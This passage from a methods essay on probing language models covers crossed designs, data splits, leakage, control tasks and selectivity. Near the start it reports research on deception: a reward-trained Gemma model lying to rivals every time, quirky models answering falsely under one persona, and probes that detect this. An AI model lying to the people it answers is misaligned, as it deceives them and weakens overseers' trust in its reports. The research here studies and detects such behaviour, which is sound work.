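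In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also failed to match the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts, which suggests that the signal is not unique to truth. The models may therefore compute the properties behind both rules whichever name appears. Mallen and colleagues doubt that this would hold for every persona in an ordinary model, where many personas share the same limited space.

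Another of their experiments fitted a statistical profile to the probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged hidden states that departed from it. With the best probes, this detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on capitals and authors, where the name in the prompt was just as visible but the model's behaviour hardly differed. So although the name alone would be enough to explain the 0.95, at least some of what the detector picked up seems to relate to how the model was answering.

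Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the study on a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and on Mamba, a matching model with a different architecture. In both, probes trained on Alice's prompts continued to match Alice's labels, so the effect does not depend on how transformers pass information between tokens.

In the ally-and-rival game from Jayabahu's later study, a Gemma model trained by reward lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 when used to read the true bit from rival prompts, while a probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. Mallen and colleagues had similarly found that a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98.4 per cent of the gap. The late switch therefore doesn't show that the property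 has disappeared, because a probe trained where property and verdict coincide may follow the verdict. However, Jayabahu's second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the probe may have read a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

Some evidence also suggests that models have a separate signal for what a persona would endorse. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models playing characters from the past. One direction separated falsehoods that people of the era believed from falsehoods they didn't, and it was nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. The study acknowledges that the truth probe may itself track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

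### Holding the text fixed

Bob's prompts differ from Alice's by a name whose meaning the model learned in training. Two 2026 studies instead keep most of the prompt fixed and change a short, ordinary piece of text, which makes it easier to see how small differences can produce a spurious result.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave models a table that assigns letters to four languages, a passage in one of those languages, and one of five instructions. The instructions were to continue the passage, name its language, give the letter for that language, say whether the passage contained a question mark, or give the letter for a different language named in the instruction. The passage's language is a property of the item, and the instruction determines whether the model needs it.

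Mazaheri measured how highly the language's name ranked among all the words that a layer's hidden state would suggest. In the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, asking for the letter moved the name up the ranking by about 9 per cent of the vocabulary compared with asking about a question mark. The model answered both questions with 94 per cent accuracy, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Yet a single linear probe could identify the language under all four instructions tested. Its accuracy was 57.5 per cent when the model didn't need the language and 80.8 per cent when the model was asked to name it, with chance at about 5 per cent for 20 languages. In the decomposition, the language is an item effect, and the instruction adds an interaction by making the language more prominent.

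As a control, Mazaheri printed the table of letters in the comparison prompts too, although only the letter task needs it, because the table contains the name of the correct language. When Mazaheri deliberately left it out of the comparison prompts, the effect grew by 26 per cent. Without this control, the result would have been larger and looked equally clean, but printing the answer would have produced part of it.

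The instruction with a substitute language tested another explanation, that looking up a letter makes language names prominent whether or not the model has to identify the passage's language. When both conditions included the lookup, having to identify the language still raised its name by 5 per cent of the vocabulary, and the effect was positive in all four models tested. The effect of the lookup itself was unstable and changed sign depending on the measure used.

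Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model represents the branch it rejects. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small network of states and chose between two branches, and a probe tried to identify a state on the rejected branch. The planned test failed. The probe was right about both networks in 2.0 per cent of pairs, against 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

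A more sensitive probe, which compared the hidden state just before the answer with the hidden states at the candidates' names, reached 68.8 per cent in exploratory tests. But only two states occupied the relevant position, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen one also identified the other. A control that inferred the other state this way scored 81.8 per cent.

Sion then redesigned the pairs so that the rejected branch contained two candidates, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired network swapped their roles. The model's choice stayed the same. The hidden states at the candidates' names were also bit-for-bit identical, because the names came before the first changed word. A decoder given only the choice and those hidden states would therefore give the same answer for both networks, and that answer could be right for at most one of them.

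Under these conditions the sensitive probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. It could still pick out a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 88.6 per cent accuracy, so the result was not simply due to a poor probe. When the changed rules came before the names, so that the names' hidden states could differ, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3 per cent. The earlier success therefore gives little reason to think the state just before the answer holds the rejected path.

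Sion's first analysis of the paired design set chance at 25 per cent, which is how often a probe that guesses independently gets both members of a pair right. That figure is too low for a probe that gives the two members opposite answers for reasons unrelated to the correct ones. For example, a probe on the coloured objects might read "accept" whenever the instruction mentions colour and "reject" otherwise. It would be right about every red square under both rules and wrong about every blue round object under both, so it would get 50 per cent of the pairs right without using any information about the objects. Sion therefore switched to accuracy on individual networks, where chance is 50 per cent for both kinds of probe.

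### One text under two written policies

Content moderation provides crossed designs with realistic rules, because the same post or image can break one policy and comply with another. According to *CoPE* (2025), platforms generally write the policies for frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes that leave little room for personal judgement. Such policies are close to rules in the sense used here.

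*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts each. Of these images, 262 must be blocked under some prompts and allowed under others. To produce the correct labels, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program then applied each policy to those facts. The three models never judged whether an image broke a policy.

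Ordinary scores were misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an average F1, a common measure of how well a model finds violations, of 61.0, slightly above GPT-5.4's 57.8. On a paired score, which gives credit only for handling a change of policy on the same image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 2.4 and GPT-5.4 got 45.5. On one half of the benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy was 50.0 per cent and its F1 was 65.9, roughly what a model would score by blocking everything if half the labels were "block". However, a model could get many pairs right without looking at the image by blocking whenever a policy sounded strict, so accuracy on individual prompts is needed as well.

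Crossed items can also serve as training data. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes training a moderation model on the same content with two different questions. The answer is "yes" when the question is about the category the content violates and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category, so the content alone can't determine the answer.

Weng and colleagues tested language models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". They also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators checked that the versions were equivalent. Rewording changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the changes from rerunning an identical prompt. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes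 as to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with such different figures. Still, 9 per cent is enough to matter when researchers interpret every changed verdict as an effect of the rule, and this is the practical reason for using several wordings of each cue.

### A lookup table for pairs

None of this shows that a model applies a rule to items it has already been trained on under both cues. If training covered all 400 combinations of object and rule, the model could store each verdict separately, such as "Tavo, colour rule, accept" and "Tavo, shape rule, reject". It would get every conflict item right, and its verdicts would contain exactly the interaction that the rules require. A verdict probe would score 100 per cent on the cross-rule test. Reversing the answer words would not reveal this memorisation if the model stored verdicts instead of words, and rewording the cue would not reveal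 it if the model recognised the new wording as the same cue.

A network could memorise the answer for every combination of rule and item, since two rules only double the number of entries and networks can memorise far longer lists of random labels. The quirky models partly avoid this problem because their test questions were new to them under both names. For the coloured objects, the researcher has to leave some combinations out of training, so that the model is trained on Tavo under the colour rule but has no memorised answer for it under the shape rule.

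## Choosing held-out and novel items

Even if the model never trained on Tavo under the shape rule, a correct shape verdict on Tavo could come from something other than the rule. The test prompt may just be a reworded training prompt, or Tavo may closely resemble other objects with the same label. The model and the probe also have separate training sets, so an object held out from the probe's may still be in the model's. In that case, the probe may be reading an answer that the model memorized.

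### Six ways to split the data

The table lists what a researcher can hold out of training, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, and what could still pass each test without the rule.

| Held out | What a remembered answer still gets right | What a similarity judgement still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | Nearly everything, through other wordings of the same object | Nearly everything |
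| Whole objects | Half, by chance | Most objects, because near-twins remain in training |
| Families of similar objects | Half, by chance | Objects whose closest remaining neighbours share their label |
| Sentence templates | Every object that training included in another template | Nearly everything |
| Combinations of rule and object | Objects on which the rules agree | Objects that resemble others with the same label under that rule |
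| Whole rules | Objects on which the new rule agrees with an old one | Most objects, if the new rule is close to an old one |

Randomly splitting prompts fails to hold out new objects when the dataset contains paraphrases. Suppose each of 200 objects appears in five wordings, which makes 1,000 prompts, and a random fifth of them go into the test set. The object in a test prompt is new only if its other four wordings are also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. On average, fewer than one of the 200 test prompts describes an object missing from training, so a lookup list of the training objects and their labels would score above 99 per cent on the test set.

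*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that this mistake inflated its earlier results. Each source item produced several rows, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set. The corrected analysis splits by question and resamples whole questions to calculate confidence intervals, because answers to the same question are not independent.

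In a crossed design, the same leak can lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. Under a random split, a probe at layer 8 scored 24.4 per cent, well below chance, because many test prompts had a near-copy in training with the opposite label. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised the score to 56 per cent. With the coloured objects, a probe that had memorised one label per object would be right where the rules agree and wrong on conflict items, so its average would be near 50 per cent, the same as if it had found no signal.

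Holding out whole objects removes this problem. In the invented language of *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, each five-token core appears in 20 different strings, so the study holds out cores instead of strings. Every token in a held-out core still occurs in training, but the combination doesn't. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning items by a fixed code computed from their identity, because a random shuffle can move items between the sets unnoticed when the dataset grows. The paper also treats a near-perfect probe score as a sign of leakage. This is sensible for messy natural text, but a perfect score may be genuine in a world as simple as the coloured objects.

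Average accuracy can understate how much a classifier benefits from repeated items. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested a classifier of purchase records. On one dataset, accuracy fell only from 43.8 to 40.4 per cent when identical items could no longer appear in both the training and test sets. Under the original random split, however, the classifier scored 54.0 per cent on test items that also appeared in training and 29.6 per cent on the rest. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since frequently bought items may also be easier to classify. The stricter split still allowed near-duplicates and shared brand names across the two sets.

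Holding out families keeps near-duplicates of test items out of training. If the 200 objects are evenly divided by size as well, about two dozen objects in training will differ from a held-out small blue square only in name. A check for exact matches won't find them. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives the example of a phrase contained in a longer one. A model trained on the longer phrase has seen every character of the shorter one, but the check reports no overlap. *Refnd* (2026) found that under a random split of biological sequences, 1,494 test sequences were at least 80 per cent identical to one in training, while only 231 were at most 50 per cent identical to their nearest training sequence. A neural network outperformed a linear model on the random split, but not when related sequences were kept on the same side of the split. Much of its advantage had presumably come from the related sequences,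 and a flexible probe could gain an undeserved advantage in the same way.

Holding out a template tests whether the result depends on particular wording, but doesn't by itself test whether the model is remembering answers. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) therefore tests new wording and new items separately. Eighty of its tests use trained nouns, 200 use nouns that never occurred in training, and another 80 use unfamiliar sentence frames.

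To hold out combinations of rule and object, a researcher can train the model on half the objects of each type under the colour rule and the other half under the shape rule, then test it with the rules swapped. The conflict items are the informative ones, because an answer remembered from the other rule is always wrong for them. A harder version leaves every red square out of training under the shape rule, so the model never sees that rule applied to that type of object.

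*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) left 10 per cent of the variable-number combinations out of training and found comparable accuracy on them, which is good evidence that the model wasn't using a lookup table. But the model had also learned a heuristic tied to its 16-line training programs. Where it relied on that heuristic, accuracy dropped sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Success on new combinations therefore doesn't establish that the model has learned the fully general rule.

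Failure on new combinations is ambiguous too. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained probes on some combinations of visual concepts and tested them on others. Even large pretrained vision models did poorly, but their scores rose as the training combinations became more varied. A probe that fails on red squares, for example, may have been trained on too few types of object.

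Holding out whole rules tests whether a model can apply a new rule or only choose among those it was trained on. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. A model can predict such a sequence by identifying which training process produced it, or by estimating the odds from the sequence alone. The second method also works for new processes. With an intermediate number of training processes, the transformer used the second method at first and later drifted towards the first, so a test with held-out rules could give opposite results at two checkpoints of the same model.

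### Items that set the rule against similarity

Removing close relatives from training only reduces the help that resemblance gives. A stricter test uses items for which resemblance suggests the wrong answer. Suppose training under the colour rule contains small red rounds (accept), small blue rounds (reject) and large blue squares (reject), and the test item is a large red square. It satisfies the rule, but it shares two features with the rejected large blue squares and only one with the accepted small red rounds. With every similarity at 0.3 and one stored object of each type, Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model gives

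P(accept) = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3 + 0.3³) = 0.22

With shape as the only misleading feature, the same model had accepted the red square 43 per cent of the time. The extra margin is useful if the researcher shows the accepted type twice to balance the labels. The 22 per cent then rises to 36 and the 43 per cent to 61, so the simpler item would no longer count against the exemplar model.

Dasgupta and colleagues built a protocol around items of this kind. They train separate copies of a learner under three conditions and test each copy on the same missing combination. With the coloured objects, where colour determines the label, the conditions are as follows:

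| Condition | Training objects | Rule learner on a red square | Exemplar learner on a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red rounds, blue squares | Depends on which feature it prefers | Depends on which feature it prefers |
| Zero shot | Red rounds, blue rounds | Accept | Accept |
| Partial exposure | Red rounds, blue rounds, blue squares | Accept | Undecided |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so accuracy minus 0.5 measures the learner's preference for one feature over the other. The second measure is zero-shot accuracy minus partial-exposure accuracy. The blue squares added in partial exposure are consistent with the colour rule, so a rule learner should score zero on this measure. An exemplar learner does worse after seeing them because they resemble the test item but have the opposite label.

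In a sentiment task on film reviews, with the word "film" as the distracting feature, a small recurrent network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly after zero-shot training and 30.1 per cent after partial exposure. The difference of about 54 percentage points counts as strongly exemplar-based. Cue-conflict accuracy was 19.7 per cent, so the network also learned "film" more easily than sentiment. In photographs of faces, networks generalised better to blond men when Dasgupta and colleagues discarded a whole group of training images. For example, accuracy in classifying the sex of blond men was 75 per cent when the training images excluded blond women and 60 per cent when they included them.

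The drop under partial exposure evidently depends on which combinations are missing from the training data, and not just on the network using the correlation that partial exposure creates between the distracting feature and the label. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested other mixtures of training data with the same correlation, 0.58, most of the drop disappeared.

However, their measure reflects how many features a learner uses, not whether it stores examples. A regression model with an extra term for the product of the two features scored as partly exemplar-based, although it stores no examples. Conversely, an exemplar system that gives almost all its weight to colour would score close to zero. Partial exposure can therefore show that irrelevant features influence a verdict, but not that the verdict came from memory.

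### Information from weights and from context

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to small transformers. Transformers that learned the labels through training, which stores them in the weights, generalised entirely by the rule. Similar transformers given the labelled examples in the prompt split their answers evenly between the two candidate labels, as an exemplar learner would. The prompt also included a third label as a check on guessing.

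Pretrained language models behaved differently when given in-context examples that paired colour and shape words with nonsense labels. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues also made a small transformer rule-based in context by training it on sequences that required a rule. They suggested that natural language provides this kind of training, and that only larger models learn from it. They did not test what the pretrained models learned through their weights.

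Later work has confirmed that the two routes generalise differently, but it has not confirmed that weights favour rules. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, note that fine-tuned models can fail at simple reversals. For example, a model fine-tuned on "Tavo is bigger than Brill" might not answer correctly that Brill is smaller than Tavo. They found that models can generalise better when the same information is given in context, and that adding inferences made in context to the fine-tuning data helps fine-tuned models generalise. This limits how far one can extend the 2022 result but doesn't refute it, because reversals are a different test from partial exposure. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that weight decay, a training penalty on large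 weights that earlier studies had linked to late generalisation, did not produce rule learning in its models.

Whether a model follows the examples in its prompt or a familiar association can also change during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews marked "negative". A model that infers the task from the examples should flip its answers too, while one that relies on the familiar association should not. Models frequently switched between these behaviours from one checkpoint to another. On film reviews, small models kept to the familiar association and large ones often followed the examples.

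*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a task small enough to check every input. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divides the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes with meaningless names. Llama3-8B received the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The two methods had similar held-out accuracy, but maps of the model's answers over the whole grid differed between them.

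With examples in context, the model tended to extend labels along rows and columns that contained numbers it had already seen. Its boundary also leaned towards the diagonal, as if it were partly comparing the sizes of the two numbers. This lean was weaker with fine-tuning. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the classes, the model gave every new input the same label, the next one in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. It even mislabelled examples from its own prompt.

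A random test set is poor at catching such a shortcut. If the true line passes through the middle of the grid at 30 degrees, a model that only compares the two numbers is still right on about 89 per cent of pairs. The other 11 per cent, which lie between the true line and the diagonal, are the conflict items for the two rules. The model would score zero on a test set made only of these items.

The hidden states also differed. After fine-tuning, they clustered by label from the middle layers onward, while in context they kept more detail about each input. A probe for the verdict could therefore do well in both cases, even though other information about the input was retained mainly in context. Confavreux and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, so the difference in hidden states may not cause the difference in generalisation.

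### Invented words and newly taught items

Researchers can't easily be sure that any real item is new to a language model trained on much of the internet. They can use invented words instead, as Jean Berko did in 1958 to test whether children could form plurals they had never heard, such as "wugs".

Testing on invented words can reveal a failure that testing on real words misses. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) varied the share of training data that followed an irregular verb pattern. A larger share improved results on real verbs, but all five architectures got worse on 15 invented verbs. The best of them fell from 49 per cent to 42 per cent or lower as the share rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

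A new word still has familiar parts, so a model may judge it by analogy with words it knows. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how the language model GPT-J, a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model turn invented adjectives into nouns, for instance by adding "-ness". The rule-based and exemplar-based models predict the same nouns for regular classes of adjective, so GPT-J's success on those classes could not show whether it used a rule or an analogy. A test that separates the two needs words for which they give different answers.

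Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed spelling as a clue to whether a noun was singular or plural. They added two new nouns to models that process images and text, representing each noun as a single token with a random starting vector. They then trained only those two vectors and froze the rest of each model, so training didn't change what the model had already learned about singular and plural. In one condition, both nouns had identical captions, and only the number of creatures in the picture distinguished singular from plural. In the other, there were no pictures, and the surrounding words showed whether the noun was singular or plural.

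The test used 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the verb agreed with the new noun. Up to three other nouns of the opposite number separated the new noun from the verb. Both models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, scored above chance in every condition, though below their scores for real nouns. Before adding the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra had fitted methods that could switch a verb's number for real nouns. These methods generally worked for the new nouns too.

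Remembered pairings of noun and verb can't explain the picture condition, since the model had never seen the new noun with a singular or plural verb. Similarity to known nouns still might. During training, the vector for the new plural noun moved towards those of real plurals, so the model may use plural verbs with "wugs" because its vector now resembles that of "dogs". Studdiford and Misra discuss this possibility and suggest that abstract and item-based learning may not be so different. The experiment does show that the resemblance is to a learned category and not to a shared spelling.

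Instructions can also introduce a whole new rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to four language models without giving example outputs. One prompt listed rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, while another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories and 57 per cent in its invented-language stories. Repeating unusual text from the prompt would not produce that difference, because both prompts contained the pairs. Llama, the only model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

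Their hardest task was a translation whose correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, where 1 is a match, and sometimes gave the exact answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, although it had done well on a similar translation that used letters. The successes probably didn't come from rules or answers the models had already seen, because a search of eight training corpora for 19 telltale strings found only one, in unrelated contexts. But GPT-4o's training data are not public. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its low score is weak evidence about newer models.

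### What a random split over sequences leaves in

The rule probe in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* is a useful example for working out what a split does. Small transformers continue sequences of numbers from 0 to 126. One rule adds the last two numbers to get the next, and the other adds twice the last number to three times the one before it. Both rules keep only the remainder after division by 127. The probe predicts which rule produced the sequence.

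Each sequence is a window of 16 numbers from a longer repeating cycle, so windows that start one step apart share 15 numbers. When splitting the data for the model's training, the study therefore kept all windows from the same cycle together wherever possible. For the probe, it drew 2,000 windows per rule at random, trained on half and tested on the other half. No window appears in both halves, but overlapping windows can be split between them, and many test windows were also in the model's training data.

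The overlap is less serious than it sounds, because each position in the window has its own probe and, under either rule, two different windows never have the same last two numbers at the same position. Memorisation by the model is a bigger concern. The model trained on 70 per cent of the possible windows for each rule, so it had already seen about 70 per cent of the probe's test set. If it had memorised which rule went with each of those windows, the probe could read the memorised answer even on windows that the probe had never seen.

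A probe that detected only this and guessed on the rest would score about 85 per cent (70 plus half of 30). In the second layer of the two-layer models, probes of the feed-forward units averaged between 97.8 and 99.0 per cent, which is too high to be explained by memory of whole windows alone. A behavioural test supports this. When the input began with six random numbers and followed a rule only from the seventh, the models predicted the ninth correctly at least 98 per cent of the time.

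The probe needs examples of both rules to learn its labels, so no split over sequences can hold out a rule here. The result therefore shows that the models distinguish these two rules on new sequences, but not whether they would represent a third rule in the same way. With more rules, a researcher could train a probe to predict one of the multipliers and test it on a rule left out of its training data.

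## Keeping the probe from memorising the labels

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can memorise labels just as the model can. Hidden states in mid-sized language models often contain about 4,000 numbers, and a linear probe has a weight for each. Such a probe can fit any labelling of up to about 4,000 hidden states, provided none is an exact weighted combination of the others. It could therefore score 100 per cent on its training set of 200 coloured objects even if the labels were random.

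Testing the probe on new descriptions of the same objects does not rule out memorisation, because the probe can link the name "Tavo" to a label it learned from another description. Its accuracy would then show that the model represents which object the text describes, which is much less interesting than showing that it represents a verdict on that object.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe passes the hidden state through layers of its own before it predicts, so it can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if hidden states preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. An MLP could therefore work out the verdict from the colour, shape and rule cue in a hidden state, even if the model never computed it.

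### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a *control task*, which it can only solve by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb". The procedure is:

1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, choosing common tags more often so that the overall mix stays realistic.
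2. Give every occurrence of a word its drawn tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states, with the random tags as labels.
4. Score it on held-out sentences and subtract the result from the original probe's accuracy on the real tags.

The difference is the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

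Nothing about the word "dog" predicts "adverb", so the control probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

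The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its extra 0.1 points are therefore poor evidence of what ELMo encodes. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not help; the MLP's selectivity fell to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of MLP was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3).

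A control score of 71.2 per cent means that the linear probe could have relied largely on word identity to reach its 97.2 per cent. Selectivity doesn't show whether it did, so the control score can't be read as the number of points the probe gained by memorising.

### Random labels need items that recur

Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the others. This maximum is high for ordinary text, where most test words also occur in training, but falls to chance when every test item is new.

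Suppose a coin toss gives each coloured object the label "accept" or "reject". If the test uses new wordings of the same 200 objects, a probe that memorises well can score 100 per cent. If the test uses 40 objects that the probe has never seen, even a very large probe should score about 50 per cent, because nothing in the hidden state predicts the coin toss for a new object. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus 50 for every probe, so it carries no information about the probe's capacity.

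*From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) demonstrates this on the intermediate states of an image generator. Its probe, a standard image network trained on 30,000 examples, reached high training accuracy on random targets but stayed at chance on held-out examples. The training accuracy showed that the probe could memorise its targets, which the held-out score did not reveal.

Other recent studies still offer chance-level control scores as reassurance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way distinction scored between 69 and 91 per cent with real labels and an average of 33.2 with shuffled ones. The paper treats this gap as evidence that the classifier isn't just separating arbitrary classes. But a probe that had memorised its entire training set would also score about 33 per cent after shuffling. As a control, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each question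 in a test for vision-language models, and it reports selectivity above 25 points at one position. If each question appears only once, the control score must be close to 25 per cent, so the reported selectivity shows little more than that the real probe scored above 50.

Such a control can still detect leakage. When each item has one fixed random label, a probe that scores above chance on supposedly new items must have seen some of them in training.

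Random labels can also be assigned to something other than the item that recurs, such as a position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed hidden states taken from a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using more than position.

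A probe that detects which rule is in force could memorise the wordings of the rule cue, because the same wordings recur across inputs. To test for this with ten wordings per rule, a researcher can pick ten of the twenty at random, label them "colour" and label the rest "shape". If a probe can learn these random labels and still predict them when the same wordings appear with new objects, then high accuracy on familiar wordings is weak evidence that the model represents the rule.

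### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*q(*T* | *R*)

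*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before the hidden state is known, *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and *H*q(*T* | *R*) is the probe's average error on new data, in bits. With equal numbers of accepts and rejects, *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. If a probe has an error of 0.4 bits, the hidden state carries at least 0.6 bits about the label. A better probe with an error of 0.1 bits raises this lower bound to 0.9 bits, so using a weaker probe only makes the bound looser.

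Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. The researchers see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language also involves it, for instance in learning what words mean.

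That is a good reason to expect memorised facts inside a language model. However, a control task measures the probe's memory, and a label the probe has learned for Tavo is not evidence of what the model has stored about Tavo.

The argument from information is harder to answer, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves show its limit. A model's hidden states are a function of the text, and different sentences almost never produce identical states, so together the states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A prompt containing the rule "judge by colour" and a description of a red square already determines the verdict, so a perfect probe would recover the full bit even from a model that had only copied the prompt. Finding out whether the model has applied the rule requires looking at the form of the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many researchers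 may care about ease of extraction, and they ask for a rigorous definition of it.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, question whether control tasks with random labels measure only the probe's capacity. If they did, a probe's score should be the same whatever hidden states it receives. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. An MLP probe scored 69.6 per cent on a control task with the trained model and 45.7 per cent with the random one. A linear probe fell from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent. Memorising a label for each word is evidently easier when the hidden states make words easy to tell apart.

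The two kinds of baseline can rank methods in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tuned a prefix for the prompt so that the language model itself produced the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points. But on the random model it scored only 13.1 per cent on real tags, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always giving the most common tag, while the MLP scored 47.9 per cent.

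Hewitt and Liang had already treated memorisation as dependent on both the probe and the hidden states. In their study, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so probes there may rely on word identity. The result from Li and colleagues means that a difference in selectivity between layers or models is not a clean measure of how well each represents the property, though it doesn't undermine a comparison of two probes on the same layer.

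Selectivity is also easy to misread as a measure of what the model has memorised. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as past tense, and for its lemma, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection in most languages and near zero for lemmas. They conclude that models learn general patterns for inflection and memorise lemmas. But mapping a word to its lemma is close to a lookup, much like the control task, so a probe is likely to score similarly on both tasks however the model works. Li and Subramani note that the lemma result may be unsurprising, because the task has thousands of classes, many of them rare.

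### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Another approach is to measure how much a probe has to learn before it becomes accurate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends the labels to Bob using as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since a label that the probe predicts with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

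Their *online code* avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of *t*₁ labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With *K* possible labels and *S* blocks, the total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their hidden states), summed over *i* = 1, …, *S* − 1

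where *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that needs few examples gives a short code.

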